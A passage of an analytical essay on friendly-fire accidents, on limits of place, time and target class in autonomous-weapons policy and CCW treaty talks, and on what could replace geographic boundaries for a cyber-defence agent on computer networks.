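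In the envelope formula, the permitted area P included friendly troops, and no exclusion X covered them. The pilots could have obeyed the clearance and still hit the Marines. A line at the bridge would have made sense while every Marine was south of it, but it became dangerous once Charlie Company crossed. Beliefs about friendly positions go out of date just as enemy sightings do, and an advance can make them wrong within minutes.

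Requiring a separate clearance for each attack might not have prevented the deaths. It would have given someone more chances to notice the mistake, but the controller would have started from the same false belief each time. Asking the battalion commander would have brought in new information, but communications were failing throughout the battalion and Charlie Company needed help quickly. A rule that forbids air attack until the battalion confirms where its troops are can leave a company under fire without support when the radios fail.

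### A Tornado over Kuwait, 2003

Earlier the same day, at 2.48 a.m. local time, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriots in the war were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

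The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its return. As it began its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew interrogated it electronically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, states that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence.

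The limit on target class was the main one that failed. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending jet could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Once the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, the rule against engaging aircraft did not protect it.

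The board listed eight contributory factors in all, several of which removed a chance to correct the classification:

- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, and no warning told the crew.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and saw less of the air picture.
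- The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.
- The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of where the Patriots were or which way they were likely to fire.

Loading the Mode 1 codes might not have prevented the shootdown if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder. Waiting to fire probably would have, since the board believed that the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits may die if the target is a real missile. The British procedure for a failed transponder did not help, because the Tornado's crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

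The Defense Science Board judged the Patriots' missile defence a substantial success over the whole war. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a jet that the system classified as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the pilot mistook for an enemy battery.

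Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, so the rate of mistakes depends on what one divides by:

- per sortie: 2 ÷ 41,000, or one aircraft shot down for every 20,500 flights
- per engagement: 2 ÷ (9 + 2) = 18%

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same 18% and calls it unacceptable. The rate per sortie looks better than it should because many sorties never came near a Patriot, while the 18% excludes every friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked and did not engage. The board estimated that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, two mistakes would be an error rate of one in a million, which was still too high with so few enemy missiles in the sky.

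The system classified the second aircraft as a "ballistic missile", although the jet could not have flown a ballistic missile's path. The error also weakens the case for letting a battery fire on that classification alone.

The board found three shortfalls. The encrypted transponder mode, Mode 4, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The air defence systems did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews had faced many friendly aircraft.

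The board's recommendations included safe return corridors for aircraft and more control for the operators. It wanted more operator control even though this could slow a crew down in a heavy attack, and even though it expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and enemy aircraft arriving together.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg also mistook aircraft for missiles. On 22 December 2024, F/A-18 fighters were returning to the carrier the Gettysburg was escorting, the Harry S. Truman, in the Red Sea after attacking Houthi targets in Yemen. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Gettysburg launched two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles. One destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports the Navy's finding that nobody died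 or suffered a major injury.

The Navy released its investigation a year later. The ship's crew had mistaken the two jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Business Insider, and had also targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing at it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy uses the code word "bittersweet" to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

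The investigators judged the captain more harshly than earlier investigators had judged the Patriot crew or the A-10 pilots. According to Particle.news' *Navy Reports Fault Training, Maintenance and Leadership in USS Truman Mishaps*, they found his decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent, and criticised poor training, weak backup from others and too much reliance on the ship's systems. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also treats some of the causes as systemic, citing the strain that the Red Sea deployments put on crews in the ships' combat centres.

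The Navy redacted the files heavily, which makes it harder to judge the routes and identification rules in force that night. But a limit on where the ship could fire could have done little on its own, because the carrier's jets have to enter any missile zone around the carrier to land, and they approach the same ship a cruise missile would target. The crew that fired therefore had to distinguish a missile from a crewed aircraft, and they got this wrong.

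A limit based on time might have helped more. The strike group had sent the jets out and could expect them back, so it could have required stronger evidence before firing during their return. But an enemy who watched the carrier's routine could launch missiles during that period.

A cap on engagements might also have helped, though it would be risky in a real salvo. The ship's crew fired at two friendly jets and targeted a third, which suggests one underlying mistake more than three separate ones. If the ship had needed fresh approval after its first shot, the second jet's crew might have avoided a near miss.

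### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), which gives the time as 11.03 p.m. on 1 March US Eastern time, attributes the shootdown to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and were in stable condition. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, which its defence ministry had reported earlier that day, according to Jennings (2026), in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject*.

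CENTCOM did not name the weapon in its statement. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. Two days after the incident, Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti pilot had launched three missiles. The Journal cited three unnamed people who knew of the initial findings. CENTCOM declined to comment on the Kuwaiti aircraft while it investigated, and neither government appears to have published a result since.

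The two accounts are compatible, because fighters are part of a country's air defences, but the difference matters for working out which limit failed. If a missile battery fired, the likely causes include a return route that the battery did not know about or criteria that were too broad, as in 2003. A fighter pilot might have been able to fly closer in daylight and look. If one pilot did fire three times, a single mistake caused all three losses, and a cap of one engagement might have saved two of the aircraft. Until investigators publish their findings, it is unclear whether place, time, class or shared knowledge was at fault.

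### What the five incidents have in common

| Incident | Measures in force | Losses | Official finding | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | No-fly zone; fighters enter first; report unidentified aircraft | 2 helicopters, 26 dead | Unclear guidance, then misidentification | Shared knowledge of an exception; then class |
| Nasiriyah, 2003 | Blanket clearance to attack vehicles north of a bridge | As many as 10 Marines killed from the air | Poor communications and a changed plan | Place |
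| Tornado, 2003 | Return procedures; self-defence rules for anti-radiation missiles | 1 jet, 2 dead | Eight factors, including very broad criteria | Class; also shared knowledge of battery positions |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Ship's air defence while the carrier's own jets returned | 1 jet, no deaths | Decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent | Class |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | 3 jets, no deaths | Kuwaiti air defences fired by mistake; cause under investigation | Unknown |

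In the first three incidents, investigators found that the people who fired had followed the rules of engagement or had acted appropriately on what they knew, although GAO criticised the F-15 pilots in the 1994 incident. Better information about friendly forces might have saved the Marines and the Tornado, but stricter obedience to the boundaries would not have.

Four of the five incidents also involved two different services or countries. The Army's helicopters and the Air Force's fighters had separate chains of command, and the British planners of the Tornado's flight did not control the American batteries beneath it. Both sides have to know the limits, but each can change its own practice without the other knowing. The Gettysburg incident is the exception, since the ship and the jets belonged to the same strike group.

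No one in the table fired because a permission had expired without their knowing, and class was the problem more often than place. But these five well-known accidents are not a random sample, so they don't establish that time limits are the most reliable and class limits the least. More importantly, armed forces investigate accidents but seldom record those that a limit prevented, since a flight is usually uneventful when a boundary stops a pilot from firing at a friendly aircraft.

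Aircraft in Operation Provide Comfort had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident before the Black Hawks were lost. That total does not show whether the limits had prevented many mistakes or the fighters had seldom met anything they could mistake for an enemy.

GAO described one prevented engagement, but only because it was investigating the 26 deaths in the shootdown about a week later. F-15 pilots were preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft that they thought was inside the no-fly zone. The officer serving as airborne command element worked out that it was outside, suspected a trap and told them to stop. They ignored him at first, and broke off only after he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base. The geographic limit worked with the help of an officer who could check it and had the authority to enforce it.

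Six months before the shootdown, Black Hawk pilots complained that fighters were locking their radars onto them too often, according to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite. Those incidents ended safely, so they did not count as accidents. The number of such incidents, together with the number of times a rule or an officer stopped a shot, would be a better measure of how well the limits worked than the accident record is.

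## Place, time and target class in rules for autonomous weapons

In the friendly-fire accidents, a person usually made the last decision to fire, even when a computer had classified the target. An autonomous weapon attacks without a person making that decision, so whoever launches it has to decide beforehand where, when and at what it may fire. Governments have begun to treat such limits as conditions for using these weapons. The Pentagon wrote some of them into its policy, and states meeting in Geneva have drafted similar ones for a possible treaty.

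### The American directive

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires enough testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will, among other things, complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The clause also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could include a cap on the number of engagements, though the clause does not mention one.

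The 2012 version of this clause mentioned only time, so a loitering munition that strayed into the next valley could still have met it by finishing its attack within the allotted half-hour. The 2023 text adds a limit on place. The clause applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against materiel targets must also meet it, even though they are exempt from senior review.

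The directive sets no maximum area or duration. The commander and operator choose the boundary and end time for each mission, and engineers and testers have to show that the weapon will stay within whatever limits it is given. Range tests showing that a drone turns back at a boundary do not establish whether a commander will later put that boundary in a sensible place.

A drone can request permission to continue only if its radio link works. If the link is jammed, it has to stop. Even when the link works, the clause does not specify what the operator must learn before letting the weapon continue, so pressing a button might be enough. A renewable cap on engagements has the same weakness if an officer can extend it without checking the results of the first shots.

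### Changes under way in Washington

The wording may change. The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, allowed 90 days for an update. That period ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

Congress may write part of the policy into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but sets conditions. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also put the directive's review process into statute, so the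 Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting its own policy.

The conditions the association lists concern what people can do while the weapon is operating and what they can find out afterwards. None of them limits the area or duration of its use. The draft would, however, create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That record could begin to show how often a limit stops a bad shot, which accident investigations seldom do.

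In July this was still a committee draft, which would have no legal force unless both houses passed the bill and the president signed it. The committee also assigned much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### The treaty draft

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also contains the amended protocol on mines. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's group of government experts had already concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations.

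During 2024 the group's chair proposed a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, comes closest to the full envelope. It calls on states to make sure that those responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". These are the limits C, T, P and N from earlier sections. A separate clause would confine the weapons to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects.

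| Limit | US directive, 2023 | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A geographic area that matches the commander's and operator's intentions | Limited geographical scope; also a "defined perimeter" |
| Time | A timeframe that matches the same intentions | Limited duration |
| Target class | No general limit in this clause | Limited types of target; military objects only |
| Number of engagements | Not mentioned | Limited |
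| What ends the operation | The weapon stops, or asks the operator | People can deactivate it in time, or it destroys or disables itself |
| Force | Binding policy inside the department | Provisional, and worded as what states "should" do |

The December text prohibits the use of a weapon if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. The limits on place, time, target class and number are among the measures that states "should" take, so a state could omit one and argue that it had controlled the effects in some other way.

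Another measure on the list would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person's involvement. Without that rule, the other measures would have little effect, since software that can extend its own search area has no real limit on place. But "significantly" is a matter of degree, so it is unclear whether the rule would cover a drone that goes 200 metres past its boundary to finish an attack.

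By July 2026 the draft no longer included the restriction on targets. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected and proposed wording to restore it, but made no similar request about the perimeter. Either the perimeter was still in the draft or the ICRC did not consider it essential.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September, and it probably kept the limits on place and time in some form. The day before, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had presented a revised draft (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He said that one paragraph on the human role was essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it workable. He had also replaced terms such as "substantially", which he thought ambiguous, with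 "material". That word is hardly more exact, since a drone operator would still not know whether 200 metres counts as material.

On the last day the chair also recorded how the group understood a "specific group of targets". In the United Nations transcript, he describes it as targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. This is close to the American definition. A weapon that picks its own targets from a general class still counts as autonomous.

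### Which place the limit refers to

A perimeter is easiest to understand for a single drone with its own camera and warhead, but the report's description of an autonomous weapon is much wider, covering "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, as a launcher is with its missile. Under the new wording, a sensor, an analysis program and a weapon that happen to work together for one attack may count. A different combination may carry out the next attack, so it may not be possible to know in advance which components will make up the weapon.

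Suppose a radar finds a vehicle, a program on a server 300 km away classifies it, and a drone 10 km from the vehicle attacks it. A geographical limit could apply to the radar, the server, the drone or the vehicle. If the aim is to protect civilians, the target's position and the warhead's reach matter most. A perimeter that applied only to the drone's flight would allow it to fire a missile at a target well outside. Drafters can prevent this by requiring both the target and the weapon's effects to stay inside the perimeter. American doctrine applies the reverse rule to a no-fire area, forbidding effects from entering it.

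### What the review conference decided

The experts' report went to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' text. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries wanted to finish a year earlier.

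On Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to less, giving the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Jurist reports that states also put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

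No limit on place, time or target class therefore became law in November. The expert group still has to draft the provisions, and a single state can block them.

### Who wants binding limits

The ICRC wants binding rules that go further than a list of recommended measures. Its August paper proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes.

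Like a time limit, this restriction on class reduces the risk that a target stops being lawful while the weapon is still searching. That may happen with the bus but seldom happens with a tank.

The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision on reviews of new weapons, has similarly argued that people can control such a weapon only if they limit how long it operates and over how wide an area. Both organisations see these limits as part of what human control means, and so believe a state should not be free to leave them out.

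The Irish Times (2026) reports that the United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty for now because they consider existing law sufficient. At the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms. At an earlier meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted that people must keep control of these weapons, but saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Turkey joined the consensus on the experts' report only on the understanding that the report created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control.

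The law of armed conflict already requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from military targets, whatever the weapon. A commander who released a drone over a city for a week with a vague target profile would very probably break existing law. But the duty is general, and governments can disagree for years about what it requires of a machine. The Pentagon already requires a timeframe and a geographic area for its own weapons, so the United States cannot consistently object to a treaty on the grounds that such limits are unworkable. A more plausible reason for its objection is that a department can revise its own directive, as the Pentagon is doing now, whereas changing a treaty would take the agreement of other states.

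Many campaigners consider limits on place and time insufficient, even if they are binding. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepted the experts' report as a sufficient basis for negotiations but regretted that it did not reflect all the progress made. Stop Killer Robots criticised the November mandate partly because it delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The objection to relying on limits is strong for these weapons, because a drone that may attack soldiers only within one square kilometre and for ten minutes can still attack a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. Shrinking the area reduces the number of people at risk but does not make the drone any better at recognising surrender.

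### Whether a very large area still counts as a limit

A critic can also accept the idea of limits but doubt the wording. If neither text sets a maximum area or duration, a commander could comply with both by using a national border as the perimeter and a month as the duration, which would give the weapon almost unlimited freedom.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose that one civilian vehicle in every 50 square kilometres happens to match the weapon's target profile at the start, and that each hour another one appears in every 200 square kilometres. For an area A in square kilometres and a duration T in hours, the expected number of civilian vehicles that match is

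M = A × (1/50 + T/200)

| Area | Duration | Civilian vehicles that match |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 30 minutes | 0.6 |
| 72 km², a GARS keypad near Baghdad | 1 hour | 1.8 |
| 2,600 km², a GARS cell | 12 hours | 208 |
| 100,000 km², about the size of South Korea | 1 week | 86,000 |

All four rows have a boundary and an end time. In the first row, a commander could check recent pictures of the whole area for anything that resembles the target. The area in the last row is too large for anyone to do that. No weapon would find every vehicle in an area that size, and a cap on engagements would still apply there, which is a good reason to keep the cap on the list.

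Automatic renewal can also make a short time limit ineffective. If software renews a ten-minute grant of authority every ten minutes, the weapon operates continuously. The American clause partly guards against this by requiring input from an operator.

The criticism is stronger against the directive than against the rolling text. The directive requires the weapon to stay within what the commander and operator intend, so a commander who intends a very large area has complied with this clause, though not necessarily with the directive's general requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The stated purpose of the rolling text's limits is to let the people responsible anticipate and control the effects. An area too large for that would defeat this purpose, and might also fall under the draft's prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated.

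Fixed numerical limits in a treaty would suit autonomous weapons that search for targets less well than they suit mines. States set such limits for drifting mines and scattered anti-personnel mines. One figure can suit all mines of a type because they behave in much the same way wherever soldiers lay them, but the danger from a weapon that searches depends on what else is in the area. A hundred square kilometres of open ocean may contain nothing but the enemy ship, while one square kilometre of a town contains thousands of people. A single maximum area for both would either rule out most uses at sea or permit nearly anything in the town.

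A test based on purpose fits both cases better, but it is harder to enforce. Commanders would judge for themselves whether they could anticipate the effects, and other states would rarely see the boundary, the duration or the reasons, because armed forces keep such orders secret. If each state set its own limits, as Russia prefers, one army could allow 25 square kilometres and another 100,000, and both could say that they had limited the geographical scope.

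A workable compromise might require the commander to record, before launch, what else in the area could match the target profile and how recently anyone had checked. Investigators could later compare this record with the result, even though it would not prevent a bad decision. A commander who had to write "unknown" for most of the area would also have a reason to choose a smaller one.

### Software outside the rules

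The American directive covers "non-lethal" and "non-kinetic" force as well as bombs and missiles, so it can apply to a weapon that jams radio signals. But its scope clause excludes "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities." The requirement for a timeframe and a geographic area, with the duty to stop or ask, therefore does not apply to software that attacks or defends computer networks.

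The experts' report leaves out most such software for a different reason. Under its description, an autonomous weapon must include a weapon and be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A program that disconnects an infected laptop meets neither condition. This distinction can look odd when applied to software on the same military network. On EJIL: Talk!'s reading, a program that helps identify targets for a missile could count as part of a weapon system, but an agent that defends the server it runs on would not, even if it could shut that server down during an attack.

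Limits on a cyber-defence agent can still follow the structure of these rules, including the named commander, the end time and the choice between stopping and asking. Neither text explains what a "geographic area" or a "defined perimeter" would be for software that can reach a machine on another continent as easily as one in the next room.

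## What could stand in for geography on a computer network

A line on a map can limit fire because physical space has five useful properties. Everyone can use the same coordinates, and an object is in only one place at a time. An attacker has to cross the space around a defended site to reach it, which gives warning. Blast and fragments weaken with distance, and commanders usually know who holds a piece of ground. Computer networks have some of these properties, but only partly.

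### How much of this a network has

The nearest thing to a coordinate is the IP address, the number that routers use to deliver data to a machine. Unlike a GARS code, however, an IP address does not mean the same thing everywhere. Organisations reuse the same private addresses internally, so 10.0.0.5 may be a printer in one office and a payroll server in another, and equipment at the edge of each network translates between private and public addresses. Internet providers that are short of public addresses make many households share one. In *One IP address, many users*, written for the internet company Cloudflare, Giotsas and Fayed report that a single address may represent hundreds or thousands of users.

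Some things on a network are in several places at once. The American armed forces run a training website on servers in several locations, but users see a single web address. Conversely, one physical computer can run several virtual machines, each with its own address.

How much warning a network's defenders get depends on how its owner has built it. An aircraft 90 km from a base has to fly most of that distance before it can attack, but an intruder with a stolen password may first appear on the machine it wanted to reach. The US Army majors Fernandes and Master explain in *OACOK, OKOCA, or OCOKA?* that logical connections determine what is close to what, often regardless of geography. If a payroll server accepts connections from only one other machine, an intruder may have to pass through that machine, and a monitor there can raise the alarm.

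On a computer network, distance gives almost no protection from the effects of an action. A faulty software update does as much damage on the far side of the world as in the next room. The damage depends on which machines receive the update and which people and services rely on them.

Networks are most like physical space in that they have known owners. Every physical component belongs to a public or private body that can restrict access to it. But two opposing forces can be inside the same computer without either knowing about the other, whereas an army would normally notice an enemy unit on the same hill.

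### Layers and colours in American doctrine

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018) is the newest publicly available edition of the American doctrine. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023) reports that a December 2022 revision is unclassified but available only to people with a Defense Department access card.

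The 2018 edition divides cyberspace into three layers. Suppose an intruder controls an attack from a rented server in Frankfurt. The host computer and its cables belong to the physical layer. The virtual machine, its address and its software belong to the logical layer. The customer account that the intruder used to rent the server belongs to the persona layer, which consists of human and automated user accounts and the relationships between them.

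A limit written for one layer may not work in another. An intruder can move to a new virtual machine without any hardware moving, or open a second account and keep the first. Several hackers can share one account. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that personas and logical targets can change much faster than physical ones.

The doctrine also colours cyberspace by ownership and control:

- Blue cyberspace is what the United States and its mission partners protect, plus anything else the Defense Department may be ordered to protect. Its standing orders cover only its own network.
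- Red cyberspace is what an adversary owns or controls. "Controls" means being able to direct a machine or link to the exclusion of others.
- Grey cyberspace is everything else.

An intruder hiding on a hospital computer therefore does not make the computer red. The rented server in Frankfurt is harder to classify, because the intruder directs the virtual machine but the cloud company can switch it off.

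Like engagement zones, these colours help to settle which forces may act where. Properly authorised American military cyber forces working outside their own network are generally limited to grey and red cyberspace. But grey includes neutral governments, banks and most of the world's private computers, so permission to act anywhere in it would hardly be a limit. Only blue describes a bounded set of machines that a defender could list.

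### Key terrain and its critics

On land, key terrain is ground that gives an advantage to whoever seizes it, such as a river crossing or a hill above a valley. *Key terrain in cyberspace* (Raymond, Cross and colleagues, 2014) applied the idea to networks, and *Searching for Digital Hilltops* (Applegate, Carpenter and West, 2017) proposed a way for military staffs to identify key terrain there. The 2018 doctrine also includes the idea, and its examples are access points to major lines of communication, places from which to observe incoming threats, and systems on which a mission depends. Holding such a place may require only a secure presence on it, without keeping everyone else out.

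Identifying key terrain helps to decide what an agent should leave alone. The server that checks every employee's password is key terrain by almost any definition, so an agent that may disconnect infected laptops should probably have to ask before it disconnects that server. In the formula for the envelope, the server would be one of the exclusions, X, like a no-fire area around a hospital.

Fernandes and Master think that the army's method of analysing terrain is not worth the effort of adapting to networks. Outsiders can see little of a network, and nobody understands all of it. Networks also change so often that any diagram is "only one configuration change away from obsolescence". They would have planners ask what an organisation uses its network for, who has which privileges, and what happens if a service breaks.

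Other critics object to the spatial language itself. The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain* argues that cyberspace exists only as a metaphor. Branch (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, examines how the American armed forces came to treat it as a "domain" like land or sea, and argues that such labels have political consequences.

A network map goes out of date quickly, as the critics rightly say, but a commander still has to tell an agent which machines to spare. The questions that Fernandes and Master suggest would produce much the same list as a search for key terrain, with a reason for each entry. The word "terrain" does more harm when it leads people to expect networks to share the other properties of land. A commander may know which server an agent will switch off and still wrongly assume that the effects will be confined to that server.

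### Six possible substitutes

A boundary on a map usually passes three tests: a unit can check it at the moment of action, the opponent cannot move it, and it gives a fair idea of where the effects will fall. Six features of networks could take the place of such a boundary.

**Physical location.** A limit such as "any machine in building 4" sounds most like a zone. An organisation can check its own hardware against an inventory, but planners may know a virtual machine's address without knowing which country it is in. An opponent cannot move the defender's racks, though it can continue the attack from another continent. Location predicts the effects of a power cut quite well but the effects of software badly, because a server in building 4 may run the appointments system for a clinic in another city.

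**Network address.** An agent can read the address on any traffic it sees, but an opponent can get a new one by renting another server. Blocking a shared address also blocks everyone else who uses it. Giotsas and Fayed found that addresses shared by many subscribers were rate-limited (slowed or refused after too many requests) three times as often as others. Yet automated programs sent, on average, 7% of the traffic from these shared addresses, against 13.1% from the others. Address-based rules can therefore affect ordinary people most, especially in Africa and South Asia, where many users share few addresses.

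A **network segment** is a part of a network that the owner separates from the rest, for example with firewalls or encryption. The owner's equipment enforces the boundary, so an agent can check it, and an opponent has to defeat or bypass a control to cross it. Segments are the only candidate designed to stop things from spreading. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that anything short of physical isolation leaves the underlying connection in place. A firewall also cannot contain the loss of a service. If an agent switches off a database in one segment, programs in other segments that need it will fail.

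An **administrative domain** is the set of machines, accounts and services that one organisation owns or has the right to control. A machine still belongs to the organisation after an opponent takes it over. An agent can check whether something is in the domain if the organisation's records are accurate, although leased services and employees' own phones can be hard to classify. The agent's actions may harm outsiders who depend on a machine in the domain, but the direct effects start on the organisation's own property, and its staff usually have the right to reverse them.

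**Identity or credential.** Software can check a password or digital certificate at every login, but a valid credential shows only that someone has it, and attackers often steal credentials. An account's privileges indicate what its user can reach, so they are a better guide to effects than an address is. They fail as a guide when several programs share an account, because disabling it to stop an intruder could also stop the nightly backups.

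**Software type.** A rule might cover every machine that runs a particular version of a web server. This is closer to a target class, C, than to a place. Owners can check which software is running on machines they manage, but malicious software can alter itself to avoid recognition. The same program may run in a bank, a barracks and a hospital, so its type is almost no guide to where the effects will occur.

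| Substitute | Can the agent check it when it acts? | Can the opponent change it? | Does it predict where effects fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical location | Yes for the owner's hardware; often not for remote or rented machines | Not the machine's location, but the attack can come from elsewhere | Mainly for physical effects |
| Network address | Yes, but not who is behind it | Easily | Poorly |
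| Network segment | Yes, on the owner's equipment | Only by defeating or bypassing a control | Partly; other segments may depend on it |
| Administrative domain | Yes, if the records are accurate | Seldom | Partly; direct effects start on the owner's property |
| Identity or credential | Yes, but a stolen one passes | Often | Partly, through the account's privileges |
| Software type | Usually, on managed machines | Often, for malicious software | Hardly at all |

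These ratings are judgements, and a badly run network would score worse in every row.

### An address that changes hands

Suppose a hospital group lets its agent block any outside address that has received stolen files, at any time in the following 24 hours.

- At 14:00 the agent detects files leaving for 192.0.2.1, a rented cloud server. It starts checking other logs before it acts.
- At 14:05 the intruder gives up the server and rents another, with a new address.
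- At 14:50 the cloud company assigns 192.0.2.1 to a laboratory that sends test results to the hospitals.
- At 15:00 the agent finishes its checks and blocks the address. The test results stop arriving, and the intruder carries on from the new server.

The agent stayed inside its envelope, since the grant covered both the address and the time, and the evidence was sound when the agent collected it. The scattered tanks had moved away from where they were seen, whereas here the address stayed the same and a different customer started using it. If the agent had also had permission to disable the remote server, it would have attacked the laboratory.

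A shorter time limit, ending the permission 30 minutes after the last sighting, would have prevented this mistake. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements showing that Amazon chose addresses almost at random from its free pool, after leaving each one unused for at least 30 minutes. The intruder still held 192.0.2.1 at 14:00, so under that rule nobody else could have received it before 14:30. The shorter limit would serve the same purpose as R/v, the time limit for a moving target.

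But the cloud company sets that delay and can change it without telling the hospital. Amazon planned new protections after the study that measured the delay, so the study's figure may already be out of date. Observing the address again just before blocking it would be safer, provided that this showed more stolen files going there and not just any traffic.

Cloud providers reassign addresses often enough to matter. *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022) describes how researchers repeatedly rented Amazon servers in one region for 101 days, starting in March 2021, and received 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the available pool. Earlier customers had left settings that still pointed to those addresses, so the researchers also received more than five million messages from cloud services, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions and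 locations.

New customers can also inherit an old customer's bad reputation, since some services, Pauley and colleagues report, refuse connections from an address because of what its previous holder did. They propose reassigning addresses that short-term customers have just released to other short-term customers. In their simulations, this cut attackers' success by 83.8% compared with the cloud companies' current methods. It would also make a long-established laboratory less likely to receive an intruder's discarded address, though another short-term customer might receive it instead.

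### Why territory still matters in law

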